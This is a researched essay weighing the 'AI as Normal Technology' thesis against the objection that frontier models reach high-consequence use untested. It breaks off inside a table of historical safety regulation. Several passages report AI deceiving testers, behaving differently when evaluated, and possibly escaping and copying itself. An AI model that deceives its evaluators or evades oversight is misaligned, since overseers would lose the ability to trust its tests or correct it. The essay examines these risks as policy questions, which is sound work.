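# "AI as Normal Technology" and the Objection That Frontier AI Has Already Skipped Safety Testing

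## What the normal-technology thesis says about speed and testing

The normal-technology thesis is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity and the internet, that its effects will unfold over decades, and that people can keep it under control by ordinary means. The name comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Kapoor is a doctoral candidate there. They earlier wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that do harm or do not work. Their essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group in California, in which AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two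 years. The timing was a coincidence, but many readers have since put the two texts at opposite ends of a scale.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, partly because organisations do not use a system for serious work until it has proved reliable. Critics answer that companies have already released frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) to millions of people, including doctors and officials, without the testing that people expect of dangerous technologies. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what Narayanan and Kapoor claimed. Their claims are mostly narrower than a short summary suggests, though one is much bolder.

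Narayanan and Kapoor use the title "AI as Normal Technology" to describe AI as it exists, predict its foreseeable future, and prescribe how people should treat it. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Calling AI normal does not make it dull or minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to distance themselves from those who see AI as an impending superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability.

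"AI as Normal Technology" presents its prediction as a median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. The essay is explicitly a statement of a worldview and does not try to defend a proposition against every objection. It assumes by default that well-established patterns in the spread of technology apply to AI too, unless specific evidence points the other way.

### Four stages and what slows each

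Narayanan and Kapoor adapt an older theory of how innovations spread, and divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed economy into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which people and organisations come to use a technology and change their work around it; it may require new structures inside firms and new laws or norms outside them. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank with the same title as the essay, gave each stage an example, a way to measure it and a list of what slows it down:

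| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps people at work | The last stretch between a working model and a working product; unreliability |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
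| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The claim that invention is slow matters least to the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI researchers herd around popular ideas, citing the decades in which the field neglected neural networks, but they hold that AI's effects would arrive gradually even if progress in methods sped up without limit. Rapid gains on capability tests therefore do not refute the thesis. In their 2025 guide, they asked readers not to count a disappointing model release as evidence for it either.

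"AI as Normal Technology" describes a "capability-reliability gap" between a method and a useful product, in which a system may sometimes manage a task but still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Benchmarks tend to hide this gap. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. The gap takes longest to close for tasks that are dangerous to practice, as with self-driving cars.

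Adoption then moves at the speed at which people change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a much-quoted survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of these people rarely used it. The economists estimated that it was used for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours, which would raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. The guide sums this up as "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment means making a model or product available, which a company can now do for hundreds of millions of people in a day. That doesn't determine whether they use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added its "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that instant deployment has removed one bottleneck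 and has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

The longest delays come last, and the main example is the electric factory. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul A. David, who found that electricity's productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station. Owners who electrified their factories saw little improvement in efficiency until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which meant different process control, more autonomy for workers, and new ways of hiring and training. Firms across many industries had to work out these changes by experiment.

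On this account, the need to reorganise held electrification back, and safety testing played no part. The 40 years are good evidence of how slowly firms rebuild themselves around a new machine, but not of how carefully anyone checked the machine before switching it on.

### The claim about testing

The separate argument about safety concerns high-consequence tasks, such as diagnosis, sentencing or driving, in which an error can seriously harm someone. Before an organisation will rely on a system for these tasks, somebody must show that it is safe enough, and that takes time. This delay in adoption is the safety speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor call the existing limits of this kind "extremely strong".

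Their main evidence is a survey they had helped conduct for another purpose. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined systems that use machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data) to predict what individuals will do and decide how to treat them accordingly. One example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The team read 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of data-science competitions. According to *AI cannot predict the future*, a newsletter post about the project, they found 47 real-world applications in these sources and chose the eight most consequential for closer study.

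Two years later, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this list, now rounded to "about 50", and looked at the methods the systems used. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables. A few used more complex methods such as random forests, and none used transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these domains lags decades behind innovation, and they call safety "a major reason". They propose that when a model is complex and opaque, testers have more trouble foreseeing all the conditions it will meet in use. They cite the health-records company Epic's sepsis-prediction tool, which looked accurate in internal tests but did far worse in hospitals.

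The survey is better evidence of the lag than of its cause. News stories and competition pages are useful for collecting examples but a poor basis for estimating proportions. An agency might also keep using regression for reasons that have little to do with safety. Regression is cheap, officials can explain it to a court, and a more elaborate model may predict human behaviour hardly any better. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this possibility. They ask for more empirical work on the lag and its causes, and say only that the evidence so far is "consistent with" strong speed limits.

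Wang and colleagues compiled their list to argue that these systems share flaws which are hard to fix and which cancel their supposed benefits, and that everyone should regard such a system as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. Yet the systems had spread widely, into criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Organisations that were slow to adopt new methods were still using old, poorly justified ones to make decisions about people's lives. The survey therefore supports the claim that uptake is slow, but not the claim that what organisations do adopt has passed a serious test, and if anything it counts against that second claim.

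Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument for the speed limit is that regulation often enforces the delay. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. The strictest form of such regulation is pre-market approval, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety. This argument mixes the three senses of "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor describe how regulators slow the adoption of medical AI, predict that slow diffusion will "continue to be the norm" in high-consequence tasks, and prescribe that society "can and must" regulate new consequential uses as they arise. The prescription is not evidence that anyone will follow it. Their example of a new area is stock trading, where curbs on automated trades came only after the Flash Crash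 of 2010.

"AI as Normal Technology" does not attribute slow adoption to regulation alone. The paper said in April 2025 that "so far, we have not seen examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks," even where there is no regulation. This claim is useful for checking the thesis because it is specific and dated, and the paper names the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric to track.

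Narayanan and Kapoor make their boldest claim about testing much later in the essay, in a passage on misalignment, the problem of AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes the order literally and seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would have given such a system the opportunity. It would first have had to perform reliably in less critical settings, where a system with no common sense would have failed. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal them, and it would be sent back to the workshop the same day. They call this step-by-step testing "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

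That claim covers organisations in general, not just those in medicine or regulated trades, and the passage cites no study to support it. It also holds only if the early tests are informative. A system that behaved well during evaluation and badly once it had power would easily climb the ladder. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and cite research that has already observed some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one, because testers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and place further defences downstream. A reader who doubts that deception can be handled this way will find the ladder much less reassuring.

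### What the claim leaves out

Nowhere do Narayanan and Kapoor say that every AI system gets decades of testing. They report lags of decades between a method and its use in high-consequence work, and they say that safety causes part of the lag. Outside readers took the point in this form. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), lists safety as one reason among others for slow change, next to the endless unusual situations that a self-driving car has to learn. (Zuckerman's own worry is about the word "normal". It implies, he thinks, that AI systems behave in the understandable ways of earlier technologies, when even their makers struggle to understand them.)

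Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a passage critics sometimes overlook, that developers of generative AI have missed even failures that look extremely obvious in hindsight. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected, and it seems that Google never tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures. "Fortunately," they add, these applications were not highly consequential. Both failures were lapses in pre-release testing, the checks of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards that a developer makes before the public or customers can use it. Developers often publish the results in a system card (some call it a model card), which also describes the model's risks and safeguards.

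That last remark shows that they distinguish between using a model and releasing it. The safety speed limit applies to uses, as when a hospital or a court decides whether to rely on a system for a given task. Pre-release testing concerns the model itself, which its developer may release to everybody for any purpose. A poorly tested chatbot is compatible with the thesis as long as people use it for minor things. The distinction is coherent, but it relies heavily on users and institutions to keep a general-purpose product out of serious work until someone has validated it there. Not all of the paper's own examples are harmless. It later mentions a New York City chatbot, "evidently inadequately tested", that told businesses to break the law, and it calls many of the uses of AI by the US Department of Government Efficiency dubious. It presents these cases as warnings to governments against moving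 too fast, but doesn't discuss what they imply about the speed limit as a fundamental feature of how organisations behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and distinct dynamics, so the thesis offers no assurance about weapons. They also concede that companies in many industries have often competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Their example of a sector where neither the market nor regulation has worked is social media, partly because it is hard to trace a harm back to a product. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble social media in this respect.

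### Resilience, nonproliferation and judging risk in advance

"AI as Normal Technology" does not recommend strict official testing before release, even though much of its thesis rests on systems being proven before they are used for serious work. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a 2017 article by the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguished four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which operate before harm occurs, and liability and resilience, which operate afterwards. Marchant and Stevens thought the first two poorly suited to AI because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They consider liability more suitable, but it is often unclear who caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage development.

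The remaining approach is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. It combines preparation with response. Narayanan and Kapoor include research funding, protection for the free press and whistleblowers, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, early-warning systems and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. They believe people on all sides could support these measures. More cautiously, they also favour open release of models and wide access to AI for defenders, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared.

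"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which is policy that limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences or a ban on models whose files anyone can download. The paper argues that such limits are unenforceable, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. It also argues that they are dangerous. If many applications depend on a handful of permitted models, a flaw in one model can affect every application that uses it, much as computer worms in the 2000s could exploit the fact that so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

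Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can judge the risks of AI before deployment, yet they trust organisations to find out whether a system is reliable before depending on it. These positions are in tension but compatible, because a hospital that validates one tool on its own patients has a far more tractable question than a regulator who must foresee everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Narayanan and Kapoor also include audits before deployment among their methods for keeping AI under control. But if users skip the local check, the thesis provides no other check before harm occurs, only ways to limit the damage.

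In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe voluntary evaluations before deployment as a fairly mild measure that, done well, could give defenders time to prepare for a new capability. But they want a much stronger justification for licensing regimes, under which a government decides which models a company may release. They see such regimes as a precautionary burden on companies that have not themselves caused the harm.

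### The September 2025 restatement

Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis in a few sentences in the 2025 guide. They argued that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its effect on society, and that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." In their view, people and institutions therefore have many points at which to intervene and can worry less about how fast capabilities grow.

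The same text separates two arguments that readers had tended to treat as one. The economic argument is that better models will not by themselves overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control even without solving how to give them the right goals. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the arguments overlap so little that one can coherently accept either and doubt the other. By their reasoning, evidence that AI is spreading slowly through the economy is not evidence that it is safe.

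The May 2026 essay narrowed the scope of slow diffusion again. Slow diffusion supports the essay's claims about jobs but not its claims about misuse, because attackers can do damage without waiting for a whole organisation to change how it works. The claims about misuse rely instead on resilience and the balance between attackers and defenders. The safety speed limit therefore restrains only those who have something to lose from an unreliable system.

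The restatement also distinguishes sharply between developing a model and deploying it. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, risks are not realised until deployment. Internal deployment does not fit neatly into either category. Developers use their own models for research, training and testing before releasing them to the public, and sometimes without ever releasing them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say whether this use counts as development or deployment.

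In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades, "not months or years". But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes future impacts look very different from past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He told the audience that he takes this possibility seriously but is not very worried about it.

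## The objection that the tests have already been skipped, and the replies

In July 2025, Scott Alexander, a medical doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* for the AI Futures Project as a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Much of it concerns superintelligence, because the group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and thinks this would defeat most arguments about how slowly institutions move. The opening part covers how AI gets into serious work today, and a reader can accept it without expecting such a loop.

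Alexander does not set his argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. The boldest adopters determine how soon a technology has serious effects, whatever the careful ones do.
2. Older decision software reached high-consequence tasks only when an institution bought it, and the purchase was an occasion to check it. A general-purpose model needs no such purchase. A doctor, lawyer or official can simply start asking it questions, with no institution approving that use.
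3. People therefore already rely on these models in high-consequence tasks for which nobody has shown them to be reliable.
4. The adopters who matter most for the future of AI are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, and they face few barriers.
5. Hence the need to prove reliability first will not hold back the uses of AI that could do the most harm.

Alexander paraphrases "AI as Normal Technology" loosely. He writes as if it predicted that fear of small inaccuracies would delay AI for decades. But the paper attributes much of the delay to the reorganisation of work, and it applies the safety speed limit only to high-consequence tasks. His misreading weakens his argument only slightly, because doctors and officials do perform such tasks.

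Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that the response, though offered in good faith, "mostly talks past us", and they declined to answer it point by point. Their main example was self-improvement, which Alexander treats as decisive but they think hardly matters, because they see the obstacles to building and using powerful AI as lying outside the AI itself. Their complaint is fair on self-improvement but harder to sustain on testing, where Alexander quotes their claim that a system without common sense would fail its early tests and offers a counterexample.

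### Who sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for the speed limit came from courts, insurers and child-protection agencies. Alexander thinks these were the wrong places to look. They dominated the AI debate of the 2010s because they were among the few settings where the simple predictors of the time seemed useful, and he regards their continued reliance on old methods as a relic. He notes that every technology has laggards, and that some government archives still resist computers with little effect on anyone else.

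Three months earlier, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had made a similar point more precisely. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, she told Narayanan that they were almost using different logical quantifiers. The slow timetable they discussed was for AI taking over *every* job, which depends on the most conservative adopters in medicine and law, whereas Cotra was asking when *some* use of AI will first have explosive consequences.

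The transformation of the economy is complete when the last adopter begins to rely on AI for something serious, but the first disaster can come as soon as any adopter able to cause one begins to do so. A rule that delays adoption by hospitals and courts therefore delays the full transformation, but may not delay the earliest possible disaster. Cotra added that regulation and public caution restrain illegitimate uses least.

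So the claim about bold adopters holds for harm that one person or organisation can do alone, but not for productivity or for harms that need wide uptake. Narayanan's bottleneck argument works well for productivity, because if one surgeon gets faster, the rest of the hospital still limits how many patients it can treat. Narayanan answered Cotra by asking which harmful uses she had in mind. He thought the world was fairly well prepared for cybersecurity threats and terribly prepared for pandemics, with or without AI.

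### How a chatbot gets past the hospital

The most useful part of Alexander's essay is his description of how hospitals used to acquire AI. A company spends years building a sepsis predictor. The hospital's medical director sits through long meetings, makes an official decision, pays the company millions of dollars, hires technicians to connect it to the hospital's records, and sends the doctors to training sessions. Alexander says even the boldest hospital is probably fairly careful.

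None of this happens with a chatbot. Alexander reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues type a treatment plan into a language model and ask it to check for red flags. He cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and he considers this a deeper use of AI than reading a sepsis score.

Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*, makes the same distinction, though he is not part of this debate. He points out that automated decision systems before 2023 were built for specific tasks, such as predicting whether a child would be in foster care two years after a first report to the authorities. A buyer of such a system knows what to test. A general-purpose model has no specific task until a user types a question, and no one is buying a system at that point, so there is no purchase to prompt the usual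 test.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not diffusion, and they apply this to doctors in particular. Most tasks are mundane even in risky professions. The survey figures about doctors include using AI to transcribe dictated notes, and only about 12% of doctors in the American Medical Association's 2024 survey reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that use sound, because an unreliable system can still be very good at catching errors. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage riskier uses.

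This reply is strong on speed, since a rise of one point in a year does not suggest that the profession is abandoning its caution. But it supports more of the objection about testing than it seems to, because those doctors began asking chatbots for second opinions before anyone had to show that the opinions were good. The patient's safeguard is the doctor's own judgement, backed by the threat of a lawsuit, rather than a demonstration that the chatbot is reliable. That safeguard works better against false warnings than against missed ones. A doctor can dismiss a silly warning in a few seconds, but when the chatbot misses a problem, the doctor has nothing to look at and may feel reassured.

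In explaining why AI adoption *feels* so fast, Narayanan and Kapoor also show how the occasion for checking disappeared. People who took up the internet in the 1990s waited for computer prices to fall, practised at work or at a friend's house, and then put up with slow connections, so they learned to use it safely as their use grew. New AI capabilities now reach everybody at once, and users have to decide repeatedly whether to try them. This account also describes the decision whether to use a new capability moving from the institution to each member of its staff.

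The AI Futures Project also disputes how use should be measured. It responds to the estimate that generative AI accounts for a small share of working hours by arguing that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Its example is the tariff rates that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Several news outlets suggested that a chatbot might have supplied the method, because four popular models recommended much the same calculation when asked. The government denies it, and Alexander claims only that it is plausible, so the story is poor evidence that AI set the tariffs. It does illustrate why hours are the wrong unit for high-consequence tasks, since one chatbot session would have been enough to supply the method.

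In another aside on this subject, Alexander mentions a study that had just found that AI tools made programmers slower. He calls this hilarious if true, and adds that if a harmful tool spreads so fast, a useful one will spread faster. The finding matters more to the testing dispute than his inference, because if the study is right, many skilled people took up a tool for their own work without finding out whether it helped.

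### Who pays when it fails

Narayanan emphasized liability most in his June 2025 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another author of *AI 2027* (Bankless, *AI DEBATE*, 2025). He argued that controls on AI have to be applied close to where it is used. Law firms and hospitals will work out what suits their own trades, he said, so OpenAI's actions do not matter very much. His example was Air Canada. The airline's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the customer lost money and sued, and the airline had to pay. Such risks, he said, have made companies slow to deploy even the simplest bots, and at least one start-up now sells insurance against chatbot errors.

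The case shows liability working, but it isn't an example of testing before use, because Air Canada released the bot first and learned about its faults from a customer. The lesson may well make the next company more careful. Liability could work this way because the damage was small, it was obvious who was responsible, and the airline could afford to put things right. It works less well when any of these conditions is missing, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept when they discuss social media.

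Kokotajlo conceded that it was "kind of true right now" that people are rightly cautious about building AI into everything, though he added that plenty of companies are not. He doubted that this caution would last. Once AI systems are extremely capable, he expects their makers to tell the president that China is deploying its own AI everywhere, and he expects the cautious professors to lose that argument. Narayanan thought the public would resist such a partnership between the companies and the state. He also thought that in fields like law and medicine, letting AI work unsupervised would bring little gain, and that most firms would not accept large safety risks for it.

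Most of this disagreement fits into one inequality. An organisation has a reason to skip the testing when

*B* > *p* × *L*,

where *B* is what it gains by using the system now instead of after a proper trial, *p* is the chance of a serious failure, and *L* is the part of the resulting loss that the organisation itself would bear. Narayanan expects *B* to stay small and wants the law to keep *L* large. Kokotajlo expects *B* to become enormous in many industries. On either view, testing before adoption is something organisations do when it pays them to. That is a weaker foundation than a fundamental feature of how they adopt technology, and it leaves out whatever loss falls on other people.

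Five months after the debate, members of both camps published a list of things they agree on. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the other camp and Nicholas Carlini, the computer scientist who brought the group together. They expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI, their term for systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable enough. They all think it possible that AI will still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand high assurance.

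That sentence is very close to the safety speed limit, and members of the AI Futures Project signed it. Alexander did not. The sentence is also about industries, so it doesn't address how a doctor uses a chatbot between patients, which was central to his objection.

### Laboratories, government and the military

Alexander's strongest argument concerns the AI companies. They are skilled at using AI, face no heavy regulation, and can use a new model internally as soon as it exists. The checks a hospital makes before adopting a product don't affect that internal use. Cotra raised the same worry in her conversation with Narayanan. She feared that companies would use AI almost entirely for AI research and make just enough ordinary products to keep investors happy, so that the outside world would see little until very late.

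Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes AI systems still have much to learn that they can learn only by being out in the world. Cotra asked him to imagine having full access to the companies' internal records and finding that AI systems had reached the level of team leaders, made procurement decisions and moved large sums of money. He replied that this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. He also backed rules that would let outsiders find out whether this is happening.

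The joint statement in Asterisk goes further. Its signatories want independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems regularly during training and again at the end, and they agree that rapid gains in capability out of public view would be dangerous. An audit just before public release comes too late if the developer has already been using the model for months.

This is also the only part of the testing dispute that depends on self-improvement. If a model became far more capable inside a laboratory between one check and the next, it might reach a powerful position without first earning trust in lesser ones, a step on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely. They do not expect such a jump, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

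The evidence is thinner for government and the military. Alexander cites a survey in which about half of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025. The contracts show that the military intends to use AI, but not how carefully it tests what it buys, and armed forces do test much of their equipment. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they offer no competing account.

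In 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, pressed the point about access, observing that AI already has a part in consequential decisions. Its example was the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's most capable model for all lawful purposes. The essay also argues, in a point Alexander does not develop, that developers who care about safety may still accept faulty models because they believe the world is safest if they reach superintelligence first. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but holds that this has no bearing on whether AI is normal, because slow adoption reflects how institutions work rather than what AI is like.

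### Attackers do not wait for proof

Most of the cases so far involve people who want the system to work properly, unlike criminals and terrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of risk.

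The inequality above explains why the concession was necessary. For someone sending fraudulent emails, *L* is close to zero, because a failed attempt does the sender almost no harm. Unreliability hardly matters either. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% after 300 tries. An attacker with time for that many tries might be happy with a tool that a hospital would reject for failing 99 times in 100.

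Not every attack is so easy to repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that is hard to write down, and bad advice on any of these could waste months. A model's unreliability may therefore slow such an attacker, but only by accident and not as a result of any testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a precedent for their hope that defenders will keep up. Automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years and anyone can download them, yet they ended up strengthening defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this was painful, since fifteen-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

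For misuse, testing is still useful only as a warning. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that an AI model could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would reveal the danger in time for governments to tighten the screening of materials and customers. When she pressed him, he accepted that some version of a pause could be justified, provided that the evidence was compelling, the pause would keep the capability from attackers, and freely downloadable models were not already as good. He said that if no warning signs appeared, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement.

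That answer makes the quality of pre-release testing important to his own position. Defenders will have time to prepare only if somebody accurately identifies what a model can do before attackers have it. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that the best models were at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. If a developer rushes or skips a test, defenders lose part of that time.

### What a counterexample refutes

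Some of the confusion between the camps arises because the thesis makes claims of different strength. The boldest is that organisations by their nature make a system prove itself in minor work first, and one organisation that skipped the early tests is enough to refute it. Alexander offers Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, after what he describes as an untested update, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The example is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because Grok apparently read an instruction too literally, which is a failure they expected early tests to catch. They could answer that a chatbot on a social network is not a high-consequence use, but they can't say that of their own example, the New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law.

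"AI as Normal Technology" forecasts that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks, and this forecast is much harder to refute. It would still hold if twenty hospitals adopted AI recklessly while several thousand others took their time. Evidence would count against it if, across many such tasks, the usual delay between a method's invention and its serious use had shrunk from decades to a few years.

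Narayanan and Kapoor's statement in April 2025 that no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks had yet appeared falls between these, and a handful of solid cases would overturn it. Doctors' private use of AI counts as adoption under the definition in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, even if their hospitals are unaware of it. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that this use is not spreading rapidly, or that most of it is not consequential. Those are questions for surveys, and the two sides quote very different figures.

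Both sides also tend to slide between speed and testing, as though a technology that spreads slowly must have passed a test and one that spreads fast must have skipped it. Each of the four combinations exists:

| | Spreads fast | Spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Tested well for its use | Covid-19 vaccines: trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, then a first dose for roughly half of humanity within about a year | Self-driving cars: over two decades of driving in gradually more realistic conditions |
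| Tested badly or not at all for its use | General-purpose chatbots: 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product | Sepsis prediction: hospitals bought a tool through long official procedures, and it missed two thirds of cases |

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the entry for chatbots. Personal computers reached only 20% of American adults in three years, but a computer cost far more than a free chatbot account, and its owner probably used it more. Readers who agree with them can put social media in that cell instead.

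The sepsis tool is the most instructive entry because everybody in this argument cites it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it to show how hard complex models are to validate, while Alexander cites the way hospitals buy such tools to show how careful institutions are. Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025), a summary of such failures, describes a sepsis algorithm, evidently the same one, as only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. It adds that many hospitals used the algorithm and that companies need not test such products before selling them. The hospitals' meetings took time but did not keep the tool out, so a slow purchase does not show that a tool was scrutinized.

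Filling the four cells proves only that neither property guarantees the other. Careful testing probably still slows adoption on average, but how fast a technology is adopted doesn't show whether it is safe.

### Trusting tests while doubting forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor trust a hospital's test of one tool more than anyone's forecast of a general model's risks, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean trials support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble future use. That is close to true when a hospital tests a tool on its own patients, but not when a developer tests a general-purpose model, partly because some future users will look for cases where the model fails.

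The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Alexander denies that safety sets any fixed limit on how fast they can improve. He argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the machines must be inefficient learners, and that can change. He may be right about learning, but a system that learned to drive in an afternoon would need just as many failure-free trials as a slow learner to support the same safety claim. Examiners can pass a teenager after a short test because they already know a lot about how people drive, but they lack that knowledge about a new kind of machine.

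The sepsis tool failed because its trials did not resemble its future use. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat it. The developer tested the tool on old records, which included those prescriptions, but on a ward the tool is supposed to raise the alarm before a doctor prescribes them. A trial on current patients would have exposed the fault. Hospitals instead discovered it after they had started using the tool, so even when a good local test is possible, there is no guarantee that anyone will run it.

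Local testing works less well for a chatbot. A doctor using one on a phone can't run thousands of trials. Any trial also covers only the version tested, and a company can replace the model behind a familiar product overnight, as xAI did with Grok.

The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, because its tests then do not resemble future use at all. Narayanan is inclined not to rely on such tests. He told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being difficult. The signatories of the joint statement agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss. They conclude that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, however well it does in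 tests.

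## How other dangerous technologies came to be tested

Narayanan and Kapoor assume by default that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They have a documented pattern for the speed of adoption, the electrification of factories, but for testing they offer little more than an assertion that organisations check that a new system works in minor tasks before trusting it with anything serious. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contains some evidence against this. They concede that companies cut corners until regulation penalised them for it in industries including American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, and in each of these the harm came before the rules.

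The table gives dates for six technologies, mostly in the United States. It tracks legal requirements because laws have dates. Companies and customers can also test technologies without being legally required to, but the table doesn't show how often they did.

| Technology | First commercial use | First binding safety test or licence | Years between | What forced it | Who had to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
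| Steamboats | 1807, on the Hudson | 1838 inspection law; 1852 law with stricter licensing | 31 and 45 | Boiler explosions, including one that killed about 160 people in April 1838 | Owners had to show an inspector a sound hull and boiler |
| Medicines | Before American independence | 1902 for vaccines and antitoxins; 1938 for new drugs | Over 120 and over 160 | Deaths from contaminated antitoxin (1901) and from a sulfanilamide elixir (1937) | Makers had to show that a new drug was safe and, from 1962, that it worked |
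| Aircraft | 1914, first scheduled airline | 1926 Air Commerce Act | 12 | Frequent crashes, and an industry that wanted the public's trust | Makers had to show the government that a design was airworthy |
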